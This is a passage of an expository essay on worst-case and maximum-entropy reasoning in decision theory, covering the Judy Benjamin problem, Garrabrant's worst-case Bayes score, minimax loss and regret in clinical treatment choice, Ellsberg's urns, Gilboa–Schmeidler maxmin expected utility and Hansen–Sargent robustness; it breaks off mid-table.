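Changing the question can change the safest forecast even if the loss function stays the same. If the die forecaster predicts only whether the number is odd or even, still under log loss, her safest forecast is one half, which loses exactly 1 bit either way. If she kept her probability of 0.59 for even, her expected loss on the 3-and-5 die would be 1.29 bits.

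This dependence on the question is an old complaint against maximum entropy. An observer who distinguishes red, blue and green gives red a probability of 1/3. One who distinguishes only red and "not red" gives it 1/2. Grünwald uses an example of this form and explains it through Kelly gambling. Suppose every ticket costs 1 unit:

| Tickets on sale | Payout if the ticket wins | Safest share to stake on red |
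|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, green | 3 for each | 1/3 |
| Red, not red | 2 for each | 1/2 |
| Red, not red | 3 for red, 1.5 for not red | 1/3 |

In every row the gambler gets her money back whatever happens. Merging blue and green into one ticket does not change the safest stake as long as the payout changes to match. The safest stake moves to 1/2 only when the bookmaker also makes the two payouts equal. The stakes 1/3 and 1/2 do not conflict, because they belong to different games, but they cannot both be right as beliefs about one ball, and the game provides no basis for choosing between them.

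Sometimes there is a natural choice of basic possibilities, such as the faces of a symmetric die. When there isn't, Grünwald proposes using the values of the *observed* quantity as the basic possibilities and guessing only about things those values determine. The results then don't depend on how finely anyone describes the rest of the world. But the observer of the bag has observed nothing that bears on colour, so under this proposal she can't make any guess about red. Grünwald accepts this consequence and advises against using maximum entropy in such cases.

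Objective Bayesians tie a person's beliefs to the language in which she can express them. Using Shannon's entropy protects those beliefs from some additions to the language, but not all. If the observer starts with the word "red" and adds an unrelated word such as "heavy", each of her two possibilities splits in two and red keeps its probability of 1/2. If she adds "blue" instead, red also stays at 1/2 until she takes into account that no ball is both red and blue. That removes one of four equally likely possibilities and lowers the probability of red to 1/3. An objective Bayesian can say that the observer has learned that the two colours exclude each other, but it is hard to see why that should count as evidence against red.

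### Judy Benjamin's map

Bas van Fraassen, whom Grünwald and Dawid list among the principle's critics, described in 1981 a soldier, Judy Benjamin, who is lost in a region divided into four equal areas. Red territory and Blue territory each contain two areas, one belonging to headquarters company and the other to second company. She gives each area a probability of 1/4. Then an officer tells her by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters area. He says nothing about whether she is in Red or Blue territory.

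Most people would leave Blue at one half. The rule that van Fraassen was criticising instead picks the distribution closest to her old one, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among those that fit the message. Since her old distribution was uniform, this is the maximum-entropy distribution. If she divides Red in the ratio 3 to 1, the divergence within Red is

$$D = \tfrac34\ln\tfrac{3/4}{1/2} + \tfrac14\ln\tfrac{1/4}{1/2} \approx 0.131,$$

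and the total divergence is smallest when the ratio of Red to Blue is $e^{-D}$ to 1, or 0.877 to 1. Blue rises from 0.5 to 0.533.

The game against Nature explains the shift. Judy is forecasting her exact area, and her forecast is scored by log loss. The message makes areas within Red easier to predict and leaves those within Blue as hard as before, so a forecaster who wants the same expected loss in both territories must give Blue more weight.

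| Forecast after the message | Expected loss if she is in Red | Expected loss if she is in Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Blue stays at 0.5 | 1.255 nats | 1.386 nats |
| Blue rises to 0.533 | 1.323 nats | 1.323 nats |

The extra 0.033 is a hedge, and the officer's message gives her no reason to think she is in Blue. If she had to forecast only "Red or Blue", her safest answer would still be one half.

The shift always goes in the same direction, which is a problem for treating the result as a belief. $D$ is positive for any odds other than even ones, so every such message raises the probability of Blue. In the extreme case, where the officer rules out the second-company area of Red, the probability of Blue rises to 2/3, the same as under ordinary conditioning on that fact. Now suppose Judy knows beforehand that the officer will tell her some odds, and that they may well be uneven. For a Bayesian,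 the average of the probabilities she expects to have after the call must equal her present one. Judy breaks this rule because she expects the probability of Blue to stay at 0.5 or rise, and never to fall.

A Bayesian can avoid the problem by conditioning on the officer having sent this message. If she thinks he was equally likely to send it wherever she was, the probability of Blue stays at one half. For 0.533 to be right, the message would have to be about 14 per cent more likely when she is in Blue, and nothing in the story suggests that.

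Objective Bayesians can answer that conditioning was never their basic rule. Landes and Williamson cite a result by Teddy Seidenfeld that gives conditions under which maximising entropy afresh agrees with conditioning. The person must learn a proposition she could already express, the new evidence must add no constraint except that this proposition is certain, the constraints must be consistent, and the conditioned distribution must still satisfy the old constraints. Where any of these conditions fails, Landes and Williamson prefer maximising entropy. Judy's message fails the first, because no combination of areas on the map expresses "the odds are 3 to 1". Williamson also sets aside people who can entertain propositions about chances, saying they would need further norms. This defends the rule for a Judy who cannot think about what the officer might say, but a real soldier can think about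 that.

The last condition can fail for the die. Suppose the forecaster learns that the number is even. Conditioning raises the probability of a 6 from 0.347 to 0.587, but the resulting distribution has a mean of 4.9. Maximising entropy again, over even numbers with a mean of 4.5, gives a probability of 0.466. This makes sense if she has learned that the *die* has no odd faces. But if she has learned only that *this toss* came up even, the mean of 4.5 still describes the die over all tosses and should not constrain the even ones. A person who maximises entropy has to know which kind of information she has received, and she cannot work that out from the formula.

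### Probabilities for mathematical sentences

Mathematicians often have some confidence in a statement that nobody has proved. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) describes, for instance, how number theorists use the Cohen–Lenstra heuristics to give probabilities to statements about number systems. There are no physical chances to calibrate these probabilities against. In *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score*, Scott Garrabrant proposed choosing the probabilities by imagining an opponent.

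He starts from a consistent theory, such as standard set theory, that leaves some sentences undecided. A *model* of the theory is a way for all its sentences to be true or false together. Each sentence $\phi$ has a fixed positive weight $\mu(\phi)$, smaller for longer sentences, and the weights add up to 1. If the reasoner gives the sentences probabilities $P(\phi)$ and the opponent chooses the model $M$, the *Bayes score* is

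$$\sum_{\phi \text{ true in } M} \mu(\phi)\log_2 P(\phi) \;+ \sum_{\phi \text{ false in } M} \mu(\phi)\log_2\big(1-P(\phi)\big).$$

This is a weighted log loss with the sign reversed, so the reasoner wants the highest worst-case score. A reasoner who assigns probability one half to every sentence scores −1 in every model.

Garrabrant proves that exactly one assignment is best. If two tied for best, he could blend them, sentence by sentence, into a third that scored higher than the average of their scores in every model. He also proves that the best assignment is *coherent*, meaning that it matches some probability distribution over models. If $P(\phi)$ differed from the sum of the probabilities of "$\phi$ and $\psi$" and "$\phi$ and not $\psi$", some adjustment of the three numbers would raise the score by the same amount in every model. Like Landes and Williamson, Garrabrant derives the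 laws of probability from the worst-case argument instead of assuming them. His proof also yields a measure of a reasoner's incoherence, which is the largest improvement the reasoner could make in all models at once.

The weights have the same role here as the payouts in the colour lottery. Suppose there are only three questions, whether a ball is red, blue or green, and exactly one answer is yes. With equal weights, red gets probability 1/3. If the red question has weight 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, red gets 0.397. A reasoner who counts length in a different notation would have different weights, and could end up with different opinions about the same mathematics.

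*Worst Case Bayes Open Problems* lists what Garrabrant couldn't prove. He did not know whether a computer could approximate the best assignment, or whether that assignment is an equaliser. His candidate procedure starts by giving every sentence probability one half, then runs a theorem prover to find lists of sentences of which exactly one is true. Whenever the probabilities on a list don't add up to 1, the procedure shifts them until they do, in the only way that keeps the score equal in all models. The score rises at each step and has an upper limit, so it must converge. The probabilities might still fail to converge, or their limit might score differently in different models, because errors could move into ever longer sentences. A proof that the procedure converges to an assignment with equal scores in all models would answer all of his questions, and he expected every answer to be yes.

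By the time Garrabrant reposted the proposal, he considered it much worse than Abram Demski's, which builds a random model by adding randomly chosen sentences that are consistent with those already accepted. In 2016 Garrabrant and four colleagues published *logical induction*, which treats probabilities as prices and requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The opponent no longer chooses which sentences are true, and can win only by finding patterns that the prices don't reflect.

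## When does guarding against the worst make evidence worthless?

Myrvold objected to equal credences over sequences of draws because nobody who holds them can learn from experience. Leonard Savage made a similar objection to Wald's minimax rule in his 1951 review of Wald's book. He complained that in some problems, a person who followed the rule would act as though completely ignorant, however much they experimented. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, remarks that Savage did not work this out, but that it is easy to confirm for clinical trials.

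### A treatment nobody adopts

An old treatment works for half of all patients. A new one works for a proportion $p$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A doctor sees how the new treatment performed in a trial and then chooses one of the two for everybody else. If her rule leads her to adopt the new treatment with probability $A(p)$, a future patient recovers with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \left(p-\tfrac12\right)A(p).$$

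A doctor who never adopts the new treatment guarantees a success rate of 1/2. Suppose instead that she would adopt it after at least one possible trial result. When $p$ is between 0 and 1/2, every result has some chance of occurring, so her chance of adopting it, $A(p)$, is above zero and her success rate is below 1/2. Never adopting is therefore the only rule that guarantees 1/2, no matter how many patients are in the trial.

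With one patient in the trial, a doctor who adopts after a success has a success rate of $p^2 + \frac12(1-p)$, which falls to 0.4375 when $p$ is 1/4. A larger trial lets her require more evidence, but her guaranteed success rate stays below 1/2 under any rule that allows her to adopt. If she adopts only after 20 successes in 20 patients, the guarantee is less than one hundred-millionth below 1/2, and a strict minimax doctor still refuses. If the new treatment works for everyone, half of her future patients will fail to recover because she refused it.

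Charles Manski proved in 2004 that minimax loss leads to this refusal when the old treatment's success rate is known. Minimax loss gives even less guidance when neither rate is known. If both treatments might fail every patient, no rule for choosing between them can guarantee a success rate above zero, so all rules count as optimal. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) describes this problem as common.

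One repair keeps the worst case but grades each rule by a quantile of its results over repeated trials instead of their average. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) considers this kind of grading. Suppose the doctor's grade is the success rate she reaches in all but the unluckiest 5 per cent of trials. If she adopts the new treatment only after at least 59 successes in 100, she has less than a 5 per cent chance of adopting it when it is worse than the old one. Her grade then never falls below 1/2, so in the worst case she does as well as a doctor who never adopts, but no better.

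### Losses that no act can avoid

Savage (1972, first published 1954) gives an everyday example in *The Foundations of Statistics*. A man about to climb a ladder wonders whether it is defective. If he throws it away and buys another, he loses 1 unit whether or not it is defective. If he uses it, he loses 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. Suppose he tests the ladder and would use it after even one result that a defective ladder could produce. His expected loss if the ladder is defective is then above 1. To guard against the worst, he therefore throws the ladder away "no matter what tests tend to show that it is sound".

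*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) proves a general version for a choice between a new policy and the status quo. If the status quo's worst result can occur in a state where the status quo is still the better choice, then keeping the status quo is minimax whatever the data. No rule can do better than the status quo in that state, so no rule can have a better guarantee. The ladder example meets this condition because a new ladder costs 1 even when the old one is defective.

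The stallholder's original table does not meet this condition. Umbrellas do worst on dry days and ice cream does worst in the rain, so each does worst when it is the wrong choice. A barometer that is right nine times in ten is useful here, because following it gives an expected loss of 0.3 on dry days and 1.3 on wet ones, both lower than the 2 guaranteed by the die. Once the town adds its charge of 10 on rainy days, umbrellas do worst in the rain, even though they are the right choice then, and the stallholder has no use for the barometer.

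Savage discusses a subtler case that he credits to Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. Someone sees $n$ tosses of a coin with an unknown chance $p$ of heads, announces a probability $\hat p$ for heads on the next toss, and pays a fine of $(1-\hat p)^2$ after heads or $\hat p^2$ after tails. The expected fine is

$$(\hat p - p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster's expected loss includes a term she cannot reduce, $p(1-p)$, which is largest for a fair coin. Because of this term, her minimax forecast is 1/2 even after 100 heads in 100 tosses. Without it, she would have the same problem as Wald's inspector and would forecast $105/110$, or about 0.955. The inspector learned from her sample because a perfect estimate would have given her zero loss at any defect rate.

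### Savage's remedy

Savage's answer was to subtract the unavoidable part of each loss, which turns losses into regrets. He disliked the word "regret" because it sounded emotional and suggested that the person would eventually find out how much better he could have done. He also doubted that the idea was his. Wald usually discussed problems in which the best act for each state loses nothing, so loss and regret are the same. Savage had assumed that Wald meant regret until Wald told him otherwise. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people still sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases.

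In the one-patient trial, the rule "adopt after a success" has a regret of $p(\frac12-p)$ when the new treatment is worse and $(1-p)(p-\frac12)$ when it is better. The regret peaks at 0.0625 in both cases, at $p = 1/4$ and $p = 3/4$. Never adopting has a regret of 0.5 when the new treatment always works, and always adopting has the same regret when the treatment never works.

No rule based on one patient has a greatest regret below 0.0625. If Nature chooses $p = 1/4$ or $p = 3/4$ with equal probability, the Bayes act is to adopt after a success, with an average regret of 0.0625. Any other rule has at least that average, so its regret must be at least 0.0625 at one of the two values. The same argument works for the rule "adopt if more than half recover" with any odd number of patients, with Nature's two values closer to 1/2. The greatest regret falls to 0.027 with nine patients and 0.0085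 with 99, while a doctor who never adopts has a greatest regret of 0.5 however many patients there are.

The man with the ladder also starts to care about tests. His regret is 2 if he throws away a sound ladder and 9 if he uses a defective one. Without a test, his best strategy is to throw the ladder away with probability 9/11, which limits his expected regret to 1.64. With a test that is right nine times in ten, he can limit it to 0.67 by throwing the ladder away after every bad result and using it after about three-quarters of the good ones. Savage proved that if a problem has a single least favourable prior, and that prior gives every state some probability, then any observation that bears on the state lowers the minimax regret.

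*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) recommends using regret to evaluate trials because a rule with a small maximum regret performs almost as well as the best choice in every state. In common settings with bounded outcomes, the minimax-regret rule is also close to simply picking the treatment with the best average outcome in the trial.

Stoye (2009) worked out exact rules in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* and found that the simple rule can be a poor substitute for them when the sample is small. Suppose the old treatment works for 90 per cent of patients and the only patient to try the new one recovers. Under the simple rule, the doctor adopts the new treatment because its record is perfect, and the regret can reach 0.20. If the doctor instead chooses at random, adopting it only a third of the time after such a result,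 the maximum regret is about 0.067.

### Where regret also wastes evidence

Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, argued that using regret does not solve the problem. He proved that for every payoff table with at least three states, whether or not it is in regret form, there is an experiment for which the minimax rule is ultrapessimistic in Savage's sense. He also gave an example in which minimax regret is ultrapessimistic but minimax loss is not.

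With three possible states, guarding against the greatest regret can make an informative test worthless. Suppose a new drug would cure 40 more patients in every hundred than the old one, 40 fewer, or 10 more, depending on the state. Without evidence, a doctor who minimises her greatest expected regret tosses a fair coin between the drugs. Her expected regret is 20 in either extreme state and 5 in the mild one. A laboratory offers a test that detects the mild state but can't tell the extreme states apart. If the test detects the mild state, she can adopt the new drug with no regret. Otherwise, she still tosses a coin, with an expected regret of 20. Her greatest expected regret is 20 with or without the test, so she won't pay for it. Savage's result doesn't apply because the least favourable prior assigns the mild state zero probability.

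Sadler (2012), in *Minimax and the Value of Information*, replied that Bayesians also decline to pay for some relevant experiments. A Bayesian who is nearly certain that the drug is far better will adopt it whatever this test shows. Sadler also pointed out that in some problems no experiment has any value to someone who minimises the greatest loss, whereas one can always devise an experiment that someone who minimises regret would pay for. The original trial is a problem of the first kind, because even an exact report of $p$ would not raise the doctor's guarantee above 1/2.

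Montiel Olea and colleagues think that ultrapessimism is a more serious concern for minimax loss than for minimax regret in realistic problems. But in their main example, using minimax regret still wastes a good deal of evidence. A policy maker is considering a programme that other countries have tried. She assumes that the programme's effects in any two countries differ by at most 2.5 times a measure of how unlike the countries are. The most similar country is 7.5 away from hers by this measure, so the true effect there could differ from the effect in her country by up to 18.75. The study from that country has a standard error of 3.9.

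If the true effect abroad is zero, the effect at home could be anywhere from −18.75 to +18.75. Her best option is then to give the programme to half the population, on average, which leaves a regret of up to 9.375. This is also her greatest regret overall under an optimal rule, and it would be the same if the foreign study had a million participants. More data would lower it only if the standard error were above about 15. A policy maker who cared only about her greatest regret would therefore not pay for a larger study, even though she uses the one she has.

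A second country in the example is 7.9 away, and its study is more precise, with a standard error of 2.4. Montiel Olea and colleagues derive optimal rules that give this study no weight. They also find that there are infinitely many optimal rules, which can lead to different decisions. If the nearest country's estimate is 15, one rule extends the programme to 90 per cent of the population and another to 85 per cent. They suggest choosing the rule that divides the population least often, which requires a preference that is not part of minimax regret.

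Savage never thought that regret justified the rule in every case. He imagined being offered, in the early 1950s, an even-money bet on whether American cars would abandon the internal combustion engine by 1970. Someone following minimax regret would toss a coin to choose a side, but almost anyone would have bet that the engine would stay. He found the rule acceptable mainly when observations are easy to obtain and so make the greatest regret small. In his preface to the 1972 edition he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

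### Regret measured in bits

Savage's remedy has a version for forecasters who use log loss. Suppose the true distribution is one of a family $P_\theta$, where $\theta$ labels the possible states. A forecaster who announces $q$ when $P_\theta$ is true has a regret of $D(P_\theta\|q)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. In coding, this is the average number of extra binary digits she uses per message because she does not know the source, which engineers call *redundancy*.

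Let Nature choose $\theta$ from a prior $w$. The forecaster's best response is the average distribution $P_w$, and her average regret is then

$$H(P_w) - \sum_\theta w(\theta)H(P_\theta).$$

This is the entropy of the outcome before $\theta$ is known, minus the average entropy that remains once $\theta$ is known. It measures how much the outcome reveals about $\theta$ and is called *mutual information*. The largest mutual information over all priors is the *capacity* of the channel from $\theta$ to the outcome, which is the highest rate at which someone could send messages by choosing $\theta$ and letting a receiver see the outcomes. The minimax regret equals this capacity, a result called the *redundancy-capacity theorem*. Grünwald and Dawid derive it as a special case of their minimax theorem for regrets, and they attribute a general proof to David Haussler in 1997.

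For the two coins with a 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of heads, the safest forecast is one half. Its regret is $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits for either coin, which is also the capacity of a telegraph line that randomly flips one binary digit in ten.

Under log regret, Nature's optimal prior is the one under which an observer would learn the most from the data, but under log loss it can be one under which she would learn nothing. Consider $n$ tosses of a single coin whose chance of heads could be anything. The fair coin has the highest entropy, so the forecast with the smallest worst-case log loss gives every sequence the same probability. A forecaster who uses it still gives heads a probability of one half after 99 heads in a row. If the coin always lands heads, her regret is 1 bit per toss.

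A forecaster who minimises her greatest regret does much better over long runs. Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron proved in 1994 that, for smooth families of distributions, the least favourable prior approaches *Jeffreys's prior* as the number of observations grows. Harold Jeffreys had proposed it decades earlier for a different reason, which was that it gives the same answers however one chooses to label the states. It puts more weight where a small change in $\theta$ has a more noticeable effect on the data. For a coin, its density is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is Beta(1/2, 1/2), and the minimax regret over $n$ tosses is approximately

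$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{n}{2\pi e} + \log_2 \pi \ \text{ bits.}$$

For 100 tosses this comes to 2.9 bits, compared with 100 bits for the forecaster who never learns. After $k$ heads in $m$ tosses, Jeffreys's prior gives the next head a probability of $(k+\frac12)/(m+1)$, which is 0.95 after nine heads in nine tosses. The forecasts are slightly worse than minimax at the edges of the range. If the coin always lands heads, the regret over 100 tosses is 4.1 bits, about 1.2 bits above minimax, and this excess does not disappear in longer runs. Clarke and Barron's guarantee therefore requires that the range of possible probabilities of heads stay away from 0 and 1.

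For a fixed number of tosses, the least favourable prior puts all its probability on a finite set of coins. With one toss, it puts probability 1/2 on a coin that always lands heads and 1/2 on a coin that always lands tails. With two tosses, those two coins have probability 15/34 each, and a fair coin has the remaining 2/17. In general, Nature needs at most $n+1$ different coins for $n$ tosses, because the number of heads can take only $n+1$ values. As $n$ grows, the number of coins grows too, and the priors come to resemble Jeffreys's.

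The forecaster's priors, like the inspector's, depend on how much data she plans to see. If she plans two tosses and the first is heads, she gives heads on the second a probability of 16/17, or 0.94. If she plans thousands of tosses and uses Jeffreys's prior, she gives heads on the second a probability of 0.75 after the same first toss. Anyone who thinks that few coins are two-headed or two-tailed would say that she overreacts to the first toss when she plans only two.

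Measuring regret instead of log loss would not help Myrvold's observer, however. If Nature may choose any distribution over whole sequences, it can give a single sequence probability 1. Someone who knew that sequence would lose nothing, so the observer's regret equals her log loss, and her safest forecast is again one that ignores the evidence. The coin forecaster learns from past tosses because Nature has to use the same coin for every toss.

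### An option nobody chooses

Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that adding an option with no merit of its own can change how the other options rank by regret. In the table below, a doctor does not know which of two strains of a disease her patients have. The first two columns of figures show cures per hundred patients.

| Treatment | Strain X | Strain Y | Greatest regret without surgery | Greatest regret with surgery |
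|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 60 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Injections | 45 | 70 | 15 | 35 |
| Surgery | 80 | 20 | – | 50 |

If the hospital has no surgeon, the greatest regret is smaller for injections than for tablets. When a surgeon arrives, the doctor switches to tablets, although she never chooses surgery. Surgery raises the number of cures she could have achieved against strain X from 60 to 80, which raises the greatest regret for injections because they do worst against that strain. The effect remains if she randomises, since the best mixture uses tablets with probability 3/7 without surgery and every time with it.

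Savage compared this to a customer who is about to buy a chicken, hears that the butcher also has geese, and asks for a duck. He agreed that it would be absurd in a rule meant to find the best act, but he regarded minimax regret as a rule of thumb for people who cannot say which act is best. Manski defends the reversal more firmly, arguing that ignoring unchosen options is not a virtue in itself and that the reversal never forces anyone to choose an act that another beats in every state. That seems a fair reply for a doctor whose treatment options are fixed by medicine, but it is weaker if someone with an interest in selling tablets decides which other treatments are listed.

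John Milnor showed in *Games Against Nature*, also published in 1954, that every standard rule has some drawback of this kind. He listed conditions that a reasonable rule might satisfy and checked four rules against them. One treats all states as equally likely. Another, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed, scores each act by a fixed weighted average of its best and worst results. The table shows three of Milnor's conditions, each of which requires the ranking of the existing acts to stay the same after a change to the problem.

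| Rule | Add the same amount to every act in one state | Add a new act | List one state twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | Same ranking | Same ranking | Ranking can change |
| Minimax loss | Ranking can change | Same ranking | Same ranking |
| Hurwicz's rule | Ranking can change | Same ranking | Same ranking |
| Minimax regret | Same ranking | Ranking can change | Same ranking |

Unlike the others, Hurwicz's rule also breaks the condition that a half-and-half mixture of two equally good acts should be no worse than either.

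The disease table shows why no rule can satisfy all three conditions if it also ranks every pair of acts, treats the states alike, and prefers an act that is better in every state. Suppose an imaginary treatment cures 44 patients with strain X and 66 with strain Y. Subtracting 44 from every entry for strain X and 50 from every entry for strain Y turns tablets into (16, 0) and the imaginary treatment into (0, 16), so a rule that treats the strains alike must rank them equally. Injections cure more patients of either strain than the imaginary treatment does, so they must rank above tablets. If new acts can't affect the ranking, injections must still rank above tablets when the imaginary treatment is unavailable.

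The same steps always favour the act with the higher total, which is 115 for injections and 110 for tablets. So the first two conditions lead to equal probabilities for the states. But if a laboratory divides strain X into two varieties that respond identically to treatment, the totals become 160 for injections and 170 for tablets, and the ranking reverses. The observer of coloured balls had the same problem when she counted blue and green separately.

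Under minimax loss, the doctor chooses tablets, because at least 50 patients always recover with them. If 30 more patients with strain X would recover whatever she prescribes, at least 70 recover with injections, which become the safer choice. Her choice then depends on recoveries that neither treatment affects. For a doctor who expects good trial data, this is a bigger problem than a change in the list of treatments, because she can fix the list before the trial but can't control how many patients would have recovered anyway.

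## How large should the set of candidate distributions be?

The doctor who never adopted the new treatment let Nature choose any success rate from 0 to 1. Suppose earlier research had ruled out every prior with an expected success rate below 55 per cent. Adopting the treatment without a trial would then guarantee her an expected success rate of at least 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the old treatment. The smaller credal set would reverse her choice even though she used the same rule.

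A worst-case reasoner's pessimism therefore grows with the size of her credal set Γ. If Γ has one member, she is an ordinary Bayesian. If it contains every distribution, she judges each act by its worst outcome. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that people who allow for too many ways a model could be wrong may find little of value to say about the decision. But if the set is too small, the reasoner is again claiming precise probabilities that she has no grounds for.

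### Ellsberg's urns

Two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. The first has 50 of each colour, and the mix in the second is unknown. A ticket on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour comes out of the chosen urn. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer either ticket on the first urn to either ticket on the second.

No single probability fits these choices. Someone who prefers to bet on black from the first urn must give black a probability below one half in the second. The same reasoning applies to red, so her two probabilities for the second urn would add up to less than 1. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people do not want to conform to Savage's postulates in such cases, and that their behaviour is deliberate and orderly.

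A credal set explains the pattern. Suppose the bettor thinks the chance of black in the second urn could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent and, for simplicity, that her utility is proportional to money. In the worst case, either ticket on the second urn is worth $30, while a ticket on the first is worth $50. The worst-case value of a ticket on the second urn rises to $40 if the range is 40 to 60 per cent, and falls to zero if it is 0 to 100 per cent.

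The description of the urn supports only the last range, but that range leads to a strange choice. If a third urn holds one black ball and 99 white ones, a ticket on black from it is worth $1, so the bettor prefers it to a ticket on the second urn. In *Decision under Uncertainty*, a survey of the field, Hill (2018) describes this preference as an often-cited objection to worst-case reasoning.

### Six conditions and a set

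Statisticians had used Γ-minimax for decades when two economists asked which patterns of choice it amounts to. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which a journal published in 1989, considered a person who compares acts, where an act assigns a lottery over prizes to each state. They imposed six conditions on her preferences:

- She can rank any two acts, and her rankings are transitive.
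- If she prefers $f$ to $g$ and $g$ to $h$, then some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$ and some other mixture of them is worse.
- If $f$ is at least as good as $g$ in every state, it is at least as good overall.
- Mixing two acts in the same proportion with the same sure thing doesn't change how she ranks them (*certainty-independence*).
- If she is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either (*uncertainty aversion*).
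- She is not indifferent between all acts.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that someone satisfies these conditions exactly when her utility $u$ is not constant and there is a closed, convex set Γ such that she weakly prefers $f$ to $g$ if and only if

$$\min_{P\in\Gamma} E_P[u(f)] \;\ge\; \min_{P\in\Gamma} E_P[u(g)].$$

Her preferences determine Γ uniquely, and they determine $u$ up to the choice of a zero and a unit.

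She differs from the Bayesian on the fourth condition, which the Bayesian accepts for mixtures with *any* third act. Ellsberg's bettor, for example, is indifferent between tickets on black and red from the second urn. Mixing the black ticket half and half with the red one gives a bet that wins with probability one half whichever ball is drawn, so it is as good as a ticket on the first urn. Mixing the red ticket with itself just gives the red ticket. A Bayesian must be indifferent between the two mixtures, but Ellsberg's bettor prefers the first because it hedges. Certainty-independence doesn't apply, since the red ticket is not a sure thing. The hedge works only if the tickets are mixed state by state, as if a coin chose between them after the draw, when Nature can no longer respond.

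The proof scores each act by the utility of the sure thing that the person considers equally good. Certainty-independence implies that adding a constant to an act's utility in every state adds the same constant to its score, and that doubling its utilities doubles the score. Uncertainty aversion makes the score a concave function of those utilities, so its graph lies on or below planes that touch it. Each plane gives expected utility under some probability distribution. These distributions generate Γ, and an act's score is the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it.

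The theorem derives a set of distributions and an imagined opponent from a person's choices alone. But it does not show that she believes the set contains the true distribution, or how large the set should be.

### Information or caution

Gilboa and Schmeidler interpreted their set of distributions in two ways. It could be a person's own opinion, an extension of the Bayesian's single prior. It could also be the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem, in which case their theorem supports Wald's minimax rule.

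Suppose someone who has never seen inside the second urn uses a range of 40 to 60 per cent. She avoids the objection about the third urn, but nothing she knows excludes a chance of 20 per cent. She may have chosen this range because she believes lopsided urns are unlikely, or because she considers every composition possible but is willing to bear some uncertainty. Hill points out that the first reason concerns belief and the second concerns taste, and that the rule doesn't distinguish between them.

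Ann is more averse to uncertainty than Bob if, whenever she accepts an uncertain act over a sure amount, he does too. Paolo Ghirardato and Massimo Marinacci showed that if they have the same utilities and both follow the worst-case rule, Ann is more averse than Bob exactly when her set of candidate distributions contains his. So a larger set can simply represent more caution.

Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, gives an example with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. One bettor thinks the chance of green is between 1/6 and 1/2 and values each bet by its worst case. Another allows any chance from 0 to 2/3, but gives the worst case a weight of 3/4 and the best case a weight of 1/4. The first values a $10 ticket on green at $\frac16 \times 10$, and the second values it at $(\frac34\cdot 0 + \frac14\cdot\frac23)\times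 10$. Both come to $1.67. The bettors also agree on every other bet on the urn, so an observer who saw all their choices could not tell which of them thinks the urn might contain no green balls.

To fix this, Siniscalchi looks for groups of acts among which a person chooses like a Bayesian with a single prior. Among acts that pay at least as much on blue as on green, both bettors behave as if green had a probability of 1/2 and blue 1/6. Among acts that pay at least as much on green as on blue, the two probabilities are swapped. The method therefore assigns both bettors the same two "plausible priors". But the second bettor actually thinks the urn might contain no green balls, and neither prior reflects that.

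The set can also exaggerate a person's doubts. Someone certain that a coin is fair might value a $100 ticket on either side at only $40 because she dislikes betting on coins. A set of probabilities from 40 to 60 per cent fits her choices, although she has no doubt about the probability. Nehring concludes in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009) that a theory of how people respond to doubt has to introduce their beliefs separately, since choices alone don't reveal them.

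This matters when one group supplies the facts and another decides. If climate scientists widen the set of probabilities they report because they dislike uncertainty, they have made part of the government's decision. It is better to base Γ on evidence, as the factory inspector did with her records of past lots, and to express caution in some other way.

### An opponent who pays for implausibility

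Economists and control engineers have a method that replaces the sharp edge of Γ with a rising price. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought it into economics. The decision maker starts from one baseline distribution $P$, her best model. Nature may replace it with any other distribution $Q$, but has to pay θ times the relative entropy $D(Q\|P)$, which is zero if $Q$ equals $P$ and increases as they diverge. The game is zero-sum, so Nature's payment counts as a gain for the decision maker, and an act with utility $u$ is worth

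$$V = \min_Q \big\{E_Q[u] + \theta D(Q\|P)\big\}.$$

To find the minimum, let $Z = E_P[e^{-u/\theta}]$ and define a new distribution by $Q^*(x) = P(x)\,e^{-u(x)/\theta}/Z$. Writing out the logarithms in the relative entropy gives

$$E_Q[u] + \theta D(Q\|P) = \theta D(Q\|Q^*) - \theta\log Z.$$

Only the first term on the right depends on Nature's choice, and it is smallest, at zero, when $Q = Q^*$. The value of the act is therefore

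$$V = -\theta \log E_P\big[e^{-u/\theta}\big].$$

So Nature's best choice has an exponential form, like the maximum-entropy distributions. Nature multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that shrinks as the decision maker's utility grows.

Suppose a bet wins 3 or loses 2 with equal probability under the baseline. At θ = 10, the average of $e^{-0.3}$ and $e^{0.2}$ is 0.981, and the bet is worth $-10\ln 0.981$, or about 0.19. Refusing is worth 0, so the decision maker accepts. At θ = 5, the average of $e^{-0.6}$ and $e^{0.4}$ is 1.020, and the bet is worth about −0.10, so she refuses.

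| θ | Nature's chance of a win | Expected gain at that chance | Nature's payment | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
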